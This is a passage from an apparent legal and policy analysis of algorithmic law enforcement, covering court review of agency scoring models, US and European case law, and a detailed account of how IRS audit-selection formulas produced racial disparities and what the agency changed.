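Even with the log, a target might struggle to prove discrimination by the model itself. If the agency pursues everyone above the threshold, it treats people with the same score the same way. A model can still select one group far more often because of what its designers set it to maximise, but that proves an unequal effect, not a discriminatory purpose. Showing that the designers foresaw the effect would probably not be enough, because the Supreme Court has long required proof that officials chose a policy because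 of its effect on a group, not merely despite it. Design documents and emails would therefore matter more than scores. If the designers had used race as an input, the specification would be strong evidence by itself.

Logs of a model's scores may be more useful for exposing biased officials who depart from the model than for exposing a biased model that everyone follows.

### Two readings of *Chaney*

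Engstrom and Ho see a possible basis for judicial review in the reasoning of *Chaney*, because Rehnquist's arguments suggest two different explanations of why courts should not review enforcement decisions.

One explanation for *Chaney* is that agencies know better than judges how to use limited staff, so judges should defer to them. If *Chaney* rests on this expertise, automation changes nothing, because a model that ranks cases is another way for the experts to allocate resources.

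The other explanation is indeterminacy. When an agency does nothing, even an expert may be unable to reconstruct why, because an official may have weighed ten factors without writing any of them down. Rehnquist's remark that agency action gives courts a focus that inaction often lacks supports this reading. If *Chaney* rests on indeterminacy, using a model could change the result, because its builders have to specify an objective function. This turns an official's private weighing of factors into a calculation that others can examine.

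Suppose an inspector who enforces a worker safety statute ignores a complaint about a factory, and a court asks why. The inspector may not remember. If a model made the choice, the agency might be able to answer that it ranks factories by the expected size of the fine and that this one fell below the threshold. The court could then ask whether the statute allows the agency to rank factories by the money it can collect.

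This reading leads to what Engstrom and Ho call a seeming paradox. Courts can review a simple scoring formula because it gives them something specific to examine. A complex machine-learning system, such as the SEC's tools for analysing text, stays protected from review because its decisions may be even harder to reconstruct than those of staff who follow a written checklist. An agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have a reason to buy the less intelligible system.

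The paradox depends partly on what a court wants to know. Complexity mainly hides how a model gets from a person's data to a score. A court could still examine the choice of objective, training data and threshold without being able to follow the calculation. For instance, it might be able to decide that an agency had pursued a forbidden goal even if it could not explain why a particular firm received a high score.

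*United States v. Texas* makes the indeterminacy reading less promising than it was when Engstrom and Ho wrote in 2020. The department had published its immigration guidelines, so they were not hard to reconstruct. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court still said that judges lacked meaningful standards for assessing such policies, which depend on limited resources and changing needs. An objective function can reveal an agency's priorities, but the legal standard for evaluating them usually has to come from Congress. The Court also relied on the President's constitutional power over law enforcement, which does not depend on how clearly an agency states its priorities.

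The agency's own documents might sometimes provide a standard. Some appeals courts have held that an agency can bind itself through guidelines, even informal ones, and that judges can then check whether it followed them. Others accept only rules adopted through a formal process. In *Chaney* the prisoners pointed to an FDA policy statement, but the U.S. Supreme Court found it vague and noted that the FDA had attached it to a rule it never adopted. The Court did not decide whether a proper rule would have been enough. If a model's specification counted as a standard, a court could at least check whether the agency had applied its own formula. But agencies would then have the same reason as prosecutors not to write down their priorities.

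### When a model counts as a rule

A challenger may also be able to argue that the model is a rule the agency adopted unlawfully. Before an agency makes a legislative rule, the APA normally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its decision. If a model counts as a legislative rule and the agency skipped these steps, a court can block the model without deciding whether its priorities are sensible.

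It is hard to predict which models count. Broadly, courts ask whether a policy binds the agency's staff, whether it substantially alters the rights and interests of the people it regulates, and how much it adds to existing law. Judges have called the boundary "baffling" and "enshrouded in considerable smog".

*McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988) is the most helpful precedent for challengers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a model to predict a company's levels of hazardous waste. The agency argued that the model was only one of many tools it used to make decisions. The D.C. Circuit agreed that officials kept some discretion, but held that the model was a legislative rule because of how they used it. An agency therefore cannot always avoid public comment by pointing out that officials are free to disagree with the model.

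The same court reached the opposite result in *Association of Irritated Residents v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had agreed not to sue certain livestock operations while it developed a method for measuring their emissions. The agreements left the EPA no discretion to enforce, but the court held that they were not legislative rules. It reasoned that otherwise nearly every settlement between an agency and a company it regulates would require public comment.

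A model that selects audits falls between these cases. It may bind staff in practice, as in *McLouth*. But the taxpayer owes the same tax whatever the score, so the IRS could argue that the model only organises the agency's own work, and the APA exempts rules of agency procedure. The answer may also change over time. Engstrom and Ho note that whether an algorithm binds staff depends largely on how much human judgement remains, which an agency can alter informally without changing the software.

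Public comment would not necessarily reveal much. When the Social Security Administration introduced a model to fast-track disability claims that were very likely to succeed, it published a proposal, but said only that the model would consider factors such as medical history and select claims with a high probability of disability. Models can also change after the comments close, because agencies retrain them on new cases. The process is also slow, and Engstrom and Ho oppose requiring it for every tool, partly because it would discourage agencies from improving tools that merely sort their internal work.

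A procedural rule can allow judges to stop the use of a system they do not understand. In the Arkansas home-care case, the residents' lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely difficult to scrutinise. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm because the state had not properly notified people of the change. This protected the residents without an expert examination of the algorithm, but the court did not address most of what might have been wrong with it.

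Talbert (2026), a data scientist, proposes a narrower test in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*. Under this test, a system may count as a rule if officials must use it for decisions that affect protected interests such as benefits or liberty, if it limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, and if it shapes the official record that courts later read. The main example is software that disability examiners must use, which leads them through a series of screens and generates the explanation of their decision. The Social Security Administration once updated the software to stop examiners from basing a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule, without amending the regulation. If the software removes a line of reasoning, a judge who reads the resulting record has no sign that it was ever available.

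This test fits decisions about benefits and detention better than it fits the choice of whom to investigate. Many audit and inspection models would fail Talbert's last condition because a selection score may never enter the record of a later case. But the score may determine whether there is a case, and therefore a record, at all.

Even if a model counts as a rule, a firm challenging it before the agency acts must normally show that waiting would cause real hardship. Engstrom and Ho think this would favour industries such as pharmaceuticals, where a public accusation can do great damage before any ruling. Two agencies using similar models could face very different chances of review because they regulate different industries.

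### Who can change a model's priorities

Because courts mostly don't review these choices, much depends on who controls the people who set the objective. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* increased the President's control. In March 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court held six to three that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

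Chief Justice John Roberts described the power to seek relief in court as central to executive authority, and cited *United States v. Texas* for the principle that the executive decides how to prioritise cases and how aggressively to pursue them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, but not governors of the Federal Reserve, whose protection from removal the Court upheld on the same day.

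The statutes still assign enforcement to the FTC, and the decision doesn't give the President direct control over the commission's software. But a commissioner who refuses to change a model's objective, or to drop an industry from its targets, can no longer rely on the old protection against dismissal. A successor willing to make the change would need the help of only the few people who can edit the model.

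Roberts argued that presidential control improves accountability because voters know whom to blame if the President can remove officials who use power badly. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands, but it assumes that voters can see what happened. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes identifying who is responsible for a decision from understanding the reasons and evidence behind it. *Slaughter* helps identify who is responsible, but it does not help the public find out that an agency has changed a weight in a scoring model, and a President may prefer that nobody finds out.

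According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not settle whether the President can directly remove officials whom an agency head appoints, and its reasoning may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Caputo notes that a February 2026 regulation, which an executive order put into effect in June, created a category of career policy positions whose holders the government can already dismiss at will. If the people who maintain enforcement models fall into this category, refusing or reporting an improper instruction will be riskier for them.

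The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, so Congress could probably still require an agency to disclose a major change in its model's priorities, or require several commissioners to approve one. Caputo would similarly require new procedures when an update to a model amounts to amending a rule. A law that dictated the priorities themselves might face more resistance. Under *Chaney*, Congress may set them, but *Texas* and *Slaughter* treat the choice of cases as part of the President's constitutional role.

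### Europe and Britain

European courts have been able to review the choice of whom to pursue more easily because privacy and data-protection rights apply when the state processes someone's data, whether or not it later brings a case. A challenger can therefore contest the selection system itself without waiting for the final decision that *Standard Oil* requires.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked different public bodies' records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and a risk model flagged people who might deserve investigation. Civil-liberties groups and a trade union challenged the legislation behind it. The court held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between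 that right and the fight against fraud.

Secrecy was central to the ruling. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not verify the government's account of how the system worked or check whether it was biased against poorer people or people with a migrant background. Bias was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Under the indeterminacy reading of *Chaney*, a court might leave an opaque system alone because it cannot reconstruct the decision, whereas the Dutch court treated the same inability as a reason to strike down the legislation.

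The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on machine learning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights group had challenged a law, based on an EU directive, under which the authorities screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The directive allows them to compare passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It also warned that if nobody can understand why a system flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the result.

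The Court tried to keep the criteria secret from criminals while still allowing scrutiny. The authorities do not have to reveal them to a passenger during the initial administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the screening works well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at stake. An official must also review each automated match individually. This was a substantial safeguard, since such reviews in 2018 and 2019 found that the system had wrongly matched at least five out of six people it flagged.

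The ruling shows that a court can demand a stable, reviewable set of criteria without requiring that they be made public, a possibility that is often missing from American arguments about secrecy. It interprets one directive and does not ban machine learning from every kind of enforcement in Europe.

In the 2025 British case *Elsbury v Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal considered whether the public could find out whether a tax authority was using AI at all. Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, had asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) about its use of AI in checking claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first refused to release the information and later refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, supported HMRC, but the tribunal overruled them both. It found too little evidence that confirming or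 denying would help people cheat, and thought that secrecy could damage taxpayers' trust and discourage honest claims.

Anyone can make a freedom of information request, so Elsbury did not have to show that HMRC had treated him unlawfully or even investigated him. This makes such requests useful to people who would lack standing in an American enforcement case. In the United States, however, Engstrom and Ho expect the freedom of information law's exemption for law-enforcement records to protect much of the code and data behind enforcement models. In Elsbury's case, the British tribunal ordered HMRC only to say whether it held the information, and HMRC could still argue for withholding the details.

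## Tax audits and the racial gap in who was audited

The IRS has stronger legal protection for its methods than HMRC had in Elsbury's case. Under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns to audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Even so, some of the best evidence on how enforcement formulas affect the people they rank comes from the IRS. In 2023, academics and government economists reported that the agency had been auditing Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not know taxpayers' race.

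### How the IRS chose returns

The IRS carries out two kinds of audit. For its National Research Program, it audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. It samples at random within groups based on income and tax credits claimed, so that analysts can weight the results to represent the whole country. The IRS uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). One estimate put the gap at $441 billion a year. All other audits, about 98% of the total for tax year 2014, are "operational", meaning that the IRS has some reason to suspect the return.

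One long-standing tool for choosing operational audits is the Discriminant Function, or DIF, score. The formula is secret, but the IRS has disclosed that it is a modified form of linear discriminant analysis. This method starts with past returns that auditors have sorted into two piles, those with a significant error and those without, and finds the weights that best separate the piles. A new return with entries x₁ to xₙ then gets the score

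D(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and a high score suggests a significant error. The IRS trains the DIF on the random audits alone, so the model does not simply learn where earlier auditors liked to look.

The IRS mostly uses a different system to choose which claimants of the earned income tax credit (EITC) to audit. The EITC tops up the wages of low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children and up to $496 for someone with none. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays claimants any amount above the tax they owe. To claim a child, a taxpayer must normally be related to the child and have lived with them for more than half the year. Since 2001 the IRS has checked such claims with a program called the Dependent Database, which selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014.

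*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the program worked. The program compared each return with child custody records and with Social Security records of children's parents, and flagged returns that contradicted them or broke other rules. From 2009 until 2024, a second model scored the flagged returns, using 44 rules that predicted whether an audit would lead to a change. The IRS then audited the highest-scoring returns first until it had filled its planned workload, and no examiner reviewed the selection. A return could trigger all the same rules as another return, plus others, and still get a lower score. Some of the program's risk scores also differed by sex, and nobody had updated them since 2001.

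### Does secrecy prevent cheating?

The IRS withholds the details of its audit selection formula because taxpayers could use them to lower their chance of an audit. This is a good reason to hide the exact weights and thresholds. More than 95% of taxpayers use a professional preparer or guided software, so one dishonest preparer who knew the formula could keep thousands of returns just below the threshold.

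The argument for secrecy is weaker for other kinds of information. The government has already disclosed that it uses birth and custody records, and a parent cannot change a birth certificate to avoid an audit. Publishing audit rates by race would not help anyone cheat either.

Disclosing the objective is harder to justify, because some self-employed people may feel safer hiding income if they learn that the IRS ranks EITC returns by wrongly claimed credits. But a public GAO report had already described the Dependent Database in 2015 as a way to find people who did not qualify for refundable credits, so stating the objective plainly would probably have added little risk.

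The IRS can keep its selection methods secret from taxpayers without keeping them secret from everyone. It explained them to members of the research team on the condition that they not publish anything that would help people avoid an audit. In a case about airline passengers, the European Court of Justice similarly let judges examine criteria that the public could not see.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

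The main study is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as a working paper in January 2023 and was later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Its eight authors include Daniel Ho, who studied the restaurant inspectors in Seattle, and economists at the IRS and the Treasury. They had anonymised data on about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, 780,627 operational audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

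Tax returns do not ask about race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). They combined the three with Bayes' rule:

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) · P(S | Black) · P(G | Black) · P(Black) / P(F, S, G)

The first three terms on the right are the share of Black people with that first name, the share with that surname and the share living in that neighbourhood, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Multiplying the terms assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. This is not quite true, but estimates from addresses alone gave much the same final result.

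These probabilities leave many people's race uncertain, so the researchers calculated the racial gap in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it blurs the two groups. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and takes the difference between the line's two ends. This tends to overstate the gap because, even among people of the same race, those with names and addresses more typical of Black taxpayers face more audits, perhaps due to lower incomes.

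If both errors run in these directions, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Treasury economists checked the directions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both errors ran in the expected directions, overall and among people who claimed the EITC.

By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, making the rate for Black taxpayers 2.9 times as high. By the higher estimate, it was 4.7 times as high. The researchers found similar gaps for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

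### Where the gap came from

In the study's main breakdown, about 70% of the gap came from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing the total put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. By the lower estimate of the disparity among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants.

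Software that did not use race selected most of these returns, so Elzayn and colleagues were confident that the IRS was not treating identical returns differently by race. They could not rule out such treatment for people with higher incomes, because officials may have helped select those returns.

Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap came from the kind of error the IRS was looking for.

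They used the random audits for this because those reveal errors even on returns that nobody suspected. They treated EITC claimants in the random sample as the whole population and selected 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate, under different objectives. For each objective, they made the selection with a machine-learning model that predicted the errors and with a hypothetical "oracle" that knew them in advance.

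| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective from wrongly claimed credits to total unpaid tax reversed the gap because the two objectives select different people. Most returns with the largest credit errors wrongly claimed a child, and the size of the credit limits how much a person can gain this way. Hidden business income has no such limit. Some EITC claimants earn a lot but hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black. By one estimate, other claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants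 to be among the top 1% for underreported business income.

About 27% of Black claimants' returns included a wrongly claimed child, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. The law may explain part of this gap. A married person can claim a stepchild, but someone who lives with an unmarried partner cannot claim the partner's child, according to the *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) by TACRE, a committee that advised the Treasury on racial equity. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, so this rule affects Black families more often, including some in which the person claiming the child helps support that child.

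The IRS's focus on credit errors explains only part of the gap. If it had audited the claimants with the largest actual credit errors, the gap among claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points, but it was 1.96. Poor data may account for some of the difference, because Social Security records were more often missing the father of a child claimed by a Black taxpayer, which made the claim harder to confirm. Even someone who thinks the IRS should focus on credit errors would have reason to object to how it did so.

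The evidence about the objective is also somewhat indirect. The researchers built their own models and could not publish the details of the IRS's. They inferred the IRS's objective from public documents and from the fact that their model of credit errors, trained on similar data, produced almost the same gap as the real audits. Running the agency's own software with a different objective would have provided stronger evidence.

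### Predicting errors and predicting dollars

An agency must also decide whether to look for returns that probably contain an error or returns on which it expects to find the most money. Suppose the IRS can audit one of two returns:

- Return A has a 90% chance of a $500 error, so an audit should find 0.9 × $500 = $450 on average.
- Return B has a 30% chance of a $20,000 error, so an audit should find 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 on average.

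A model that predicts whether there is an error selects taxpayer A, while one that predicts the dollar amount of the error selects taxpayer B. Both models work correctly and use the same facts about the two taxpayers.

Audit costs can change the choice again. In the data that Elzayn and colleagues used, the average audit of an EITC return cost the IRS $369.70 if the taxpayer had substantial business income and $23.09 otherwise. If B has substantial business income and A does not, the IRS could audit 16 returns like A for the price of auditing B, and would expect to find 16 × $450 = $7,200. If the IRS were told to maximise the amount it finds per dollar of its audit budget, it would therefore choose A again.

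Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared these objectives on real returns. Using the random audits from 2010 to 2014, they trained several models and used each to select the top 0.644% of returns, the average audit rate in those years. They counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by at least $200.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave very different results depending on what it predicted. When it predicted whether a return was wrong, its no-change rate was only 3.5%, and the audits would have found about $3 billion a year. It chose mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. When it predicted the dollar amount of the error, it shifted heavily towards high earners, and the audits would have found about $10 billion, but its no-change rate rose to 23.3%.

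A simpler linear model, similar in type to the DIF, fell in between, with a no-change rate of 12.8% and about $6 billion found. It also selected more people as incomes rose. Replacing it with the more accurate error-finding model would have halved the money found and shifted audits toward people with lower incomes. One reason is that high earners' errors are harder to predict, so a model that ranks returns by its confidence tends to pass over theirs.

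Choosing audits by predicted dollars has a drawback, because almost one in four of those audits would have burdened someone who owed little or no additional tax. GAO notes that IRS policy treats a low no-change rate as a sign of fairness for this reason. But the IRS's rate was misleading, because when a taxpayer in a pre-refund audit did not answer its letters, the agency withheld the disputed refund and recorded a change. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits ended in non-response in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Officials believed that few non-responders were eligible for the EITC, but acknowledged that some probably were. An agency that uses these results to choose future audits may come to select people who do not answer letters rather than people who owe tax.

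Black and colleagues also tried to make the error-finding model fairer by adding constraints, but this worked much less well than changing what the model predicted. One constraint required the model to audit honest taxpayers at the same rate in every income group, and to do the same for dishonest taxpayers. The constrained model found $0.5 billion, down from about $3 billion, and still audited the highest earners too little relative to their true errors.

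An audit of someone in the top tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, partly because the IRS chooses to audit poorer people by letter and treat a failure to reply as an error. In a test with a fixed budget of $125 million, choosing the audits with the best return per dollar spent sent auditors almost exclusively to people with low incomes, even when the model predicted dollar amounts. A bigger budget could therefore change whom the IRS audits without any change to the model.

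Henderson, Chugg and colleagues studied whether the IRS could combine its random and operational audits. An agency that audits only the returns it expects to yield the most money learns little about the rest. Using random audit data from 2006 to 2014, they found that this approach collected plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of the overall tax gap. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

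One proposed method gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit but lets analysts calculate that chance for each return. If a return had a one in ten chance, its result counts ten times in the estimate for all returns, because it also represents similar returns that the IRS did not pick. The estimate is unbiased but varies more from sample to sample. The strategies that found more money also tended to select more high earners.

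In Henderson and colleagues' tests, which compared focused audits with more random ones, strategies that found more money had fewer no-change audits. This need not contradict Black and colleagues, who compared a search for dollars with a search for any error.

Random audits burden honest taxpayers, and there has been pressure to cut them. They also allowed the researchers to compare the IRS's choices with errors on returns it had no reason to suspect. Without them, an outsider could still have found the racial gap, but would have struggled to show that selecting audits for a different objective would reverse it.

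### What the IRS admitted and changed

The chair of the Senate Finance Committee, Ron Wyden, asked the IRS to respond to the working paper. In May 2023 the new commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to senators that early results from the agency's own research also indicated that the IRS might be auditing Black taxpayers more often than their share of the population would suggest. The Journal of Accountancy reported the study's finding that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of EITC audits.

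Werfel (2023) set out the changes that September in *Prepared Remarks*. The IRS would conduct far fewer audits by letter of people who claimed refundable credits, update the way it scored EITC returns, and test two alternative ways of selecting them for audit. He promised to publish the results of both tests. The agency would use estimates of race to study past audits, but never to decide whom to audit.

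The IRS kept its promise to cut EITC audits. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that handles most of these audits started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 the next year, a 53% drop. The division moved much of its staff time to other audits, which rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The IRS also began using the new scoring model in 2024.

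The IRS can audit fewer people without selecting them more fairly. If it had halved its audits of every group of EITC claimants, the rates in the table would have fallen from 3.00% and 1.04% to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap in percentage points would also have halved, but a Black claimant would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited.

In May 2025 it was not yet clear whether audit selection had become fairer. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the new model but thought it was too early to report the findings. One of the two tests, which looked for false business expenses as the study had suggested, had begun in August 2024. The other was due to start in fiscal year 2025 and produce results about a year later, in 2026. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the gap, and the agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.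 GAO had made six recommendations, including that the IRS calculate a no-change rate that excludes people who did not respond. The IRS accepted all six, but they were still open at GAO's January 2025 update. The agency did not expect to finish its guidance on using research about unequal audits until January 2026.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the agency's account. IRS staff argued that dishonest tax preparers had contributed to the gap, but the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (TACRE) looked at the figures and could not verify this. Black taxpayers made up 26% of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of claimants overall, a much smaller difference than the one in audit rates. TACRE also reported in September 2024 that it did not have the data to judge whether the IRS's changes would work.

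### How much a written rule helped

The researchers could have used the same method to find the gap even if officials had picked every return by hand, because they needed only names, addresses and a record of whom the IRS had audited. Ho had earlier used records of human decisions to find unequal treatment by restaurant inspectors.

Automation helped more with explaining the gap. Because the selection of EITC returns was automatic, the researchers could rule out the possibility that hundreds of examiners were reacting to names or addresses. They could then try other objectives on the same taxpayers and see the gap reverse. Automation also meant the IRS could replace one scoring system instead of retraining many examiners. However, selecting returns for total unpaid tax would have raised the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and increased the cost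 of those audits almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would easily exceed this cost, but besides new software, the IRS would first have needed more staff able to do the work.

The rule also operated for a long time before anyone measured its effect by race. The Dependent Database began in 2001, and the working paper appeared in 2023. There were warnings in between. A 2019 article found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, and in 2021 TIGTA found a disproportionate number of EITC audits in five southern states. IRS managers reviewed the program every year but judged it mainly by its no-change rate. A system can do well on that measure while concentrating on one group's errors and neglecting another's, so the reviews were unlikely to reveal the problem.

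Individual taxpayers could not notice the gap either. Someone who received a letter about a child's eligibility could dispute the claim, but could not see that a self-employed neighbour with a larger error had received no letter. In the tax-exempt screening affair, the bias was obvious to anyone who saw the words on the list, but a rule about birth records and tax credits contains no reference to race, and its racial effect appears only in the totals.

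Outsiders saw those totals because the IRS and the Treasury gave them access. The Treasury also reviewed the results before publication to protect confidential information. Once the study was public, the usual oversight worked reasonably well. A senator demanded an answer, the commissioner gave one, and two watchdogs examined the response. But no court or statute had required the IRS to allow the research, and an agency that expected an embarrassing result could have refused.

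It is hard to say who should have answered for the IRS's focus on EITC claimants. The focus goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to protect the credit's funding from House Republicans. Congress did not require the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax, but the Treasury's advisers found that Congress, GAO and TIGTA had all pushed for more EITC audits because they were worried about improper payments. The bodies that later questioned the IRS about the racial gap had therefore helped create the pressure behind it. Werfel, who had to explain the gap, took office after the researchers had found it.

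## IRS models that replaced human screeners, and their inspectors

People wrote the rules in the program that selected EITC returns, but since 2017 the IRS has also been building models whose rules nobody writes. These models compare each tax return with others filed for the same year and flag entries that don't fit. Federal watchdogs have examined the models several times and learned a good deal because the IRS had documented parts of the work, but they also ran into missing comparisons, an incomplete list of systems and a shrinking staff.

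### Three models

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a model that took over classification, the step that decides what, if anything, an auditor should examine in a return and what kind of employee should do it. The older DIF score ranks returns, and the top-ranked ones go to classification. Examiners used to classify returns by hand. IRS managers said that different employees reached different results from the same pool of returns, as the restaurant inspectors in Seattle did, and that the work took examiners away from audits.

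The model calculates an expected amount for every line the taxpayer filled in and compares it with the amount reported. The lines with the largest differences get the highest risk scores, and the top three issues go to an examiner with the return. A human classifier could conclude that nothing on a return deserved an audit, but the model supplies three issues for each selected return, so the examiner has to notice if none of them matters. Examiners can drop the suggested issues and add their own.

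The IRS moved 14 classifiers to audit work and estimated that this could produce about $26.1 million a year in additional tax, or nearly $1.9 million per person. The figure reflects the added audit work and doesn't measure whether the model picks better issues than the classifiers did.

The IRS has also piloted a model that chooses which individuals to audit by adding up the risk across each return. In the pilot, it brought in more tax per hour of audit time, but more of the audits ended with no change. As of May 2025, managers had not decided whether to use it. To do so, they would have to reconcile it with a former Treasury Secretary's instruction not to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000. The pilot exposed a policy choice before the agency had made it, which rarely happens when officials pick cases one at a time.

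Since March 2021, the IRS has used a model called the Line Anomaly Recommender to find returns on which new auditors can train. The model covers corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, and scores each line and then the whole return. Staff review its output by hand, apply further filters, or do both. The reviewers don't see the scores, which should make them less likely to simply agree with the model. The IRS adopted it after tests suggested that it would find more non-compliant returns than an older scoring system. Nearly half of the audits from the older system had ended with no change.

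The Large Partnership Compliance model covers businesses that the IRS had mostly stopped auditing. A partnership passes its profits on to its partners instead of paying income tax on them, and those partners may themselves be partnerships, so profits can pass through many tiers. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), partnerships with at least $10 million in assets filed 140,577 returns for tax year 2011 and 334,686 for 2023. Over the same period the audit rate fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%.

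The partnership model combines a search for unusual entries with tax specialists' knowledge of risky transactions. For tax year 2021, it analysed 282,884 returns and identified 1,617 of the largest partnerships. The IRS selected 150 of these from a range of industries, chose 78 returns to audit, and later added related partnerships, bringing the total to 82. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

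### Unusual returns and wrong returns

The DIF is a supervised model, which means that its builders train it on returns that auditors have already checked. TIGTA describes the newer models as unsupervised. They use current returns, and nobody has marked those returns as right or wrong. For one line of a return, the basic calculation is

r = x − x̂

where x is the amount the taxpayer reported and x̂ is the amount the model expects, given the other lines and the patterns in other people's returns. A larger difference r means a higher risk score. TIGTA blacked out much of the further technical detail in the public version of its report.

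Suppose a self-employed hairdresser reports $80,000 in income and $30,000 in car expenses. If the model expects about $5,000 in car expenses, the $25,000 difference gives that line a high score. The hairdresser may have invented the mileage, but they may also drive long distances to visit elderly clients or have entered the salon's rent on the wrong line. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because its data don't include what an audit would have found.

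The opposite error, missing someone who cheats, is harder to spot because the expected amount depends on what people report, which may not be true. If most people in a cash trade leave out a fifth of their takings, a person who does the same looks ordinary, and an honest person who declares everything might even stand out. The IRS dealt with part of this problem in the pilot selection model by assuming that cheats understate income or overstate expenses, so unusually high income need not count against anyone. That assumption doesn't help to find cheating that is common to most of a trade.

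Still, the delay in getting audit results is a good reason to use such models. The corporate and partnership audits that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average, whereas a model trained on this year's returns can reflect a new tax law almost at once.

Eventually, though, the IRS needs audit results to learn whether the unusual returns were wrong. TIGTA recommended feeding closed audits back into the models. The IRS could then remove issues that the model keeps suggesting but that never lead to an adjustment, and add errors that examiners keep finding but the model missed. The agency already had the data for individual returns, because examiners record their adjustments issue by issue.

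Anomaly detection also makes an agency's priorities harder to see. Legislators can get some idea of whom the agency is targeting from an objective such as "wrongly claimed credits," but almost none from "distance from the expected amount." Smaller choices set the priorities, such as which returns the model's builders compare and how much weight they give each line. An outsider would probably have to run the model to see whom it selects.

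### Whether the models beat the people

TIGTA's auditors established what each model replaced, roughly how it worked, how the IRS had tested it and what the contractors cost. But the IRS had no adequate process for checking after launch whether the models worked better than the earlier methods, so the auditors could not determine whether any of them did.

| Model | Tests before launch | Evidence after launch, as of May 2025 |
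|---|---|---|
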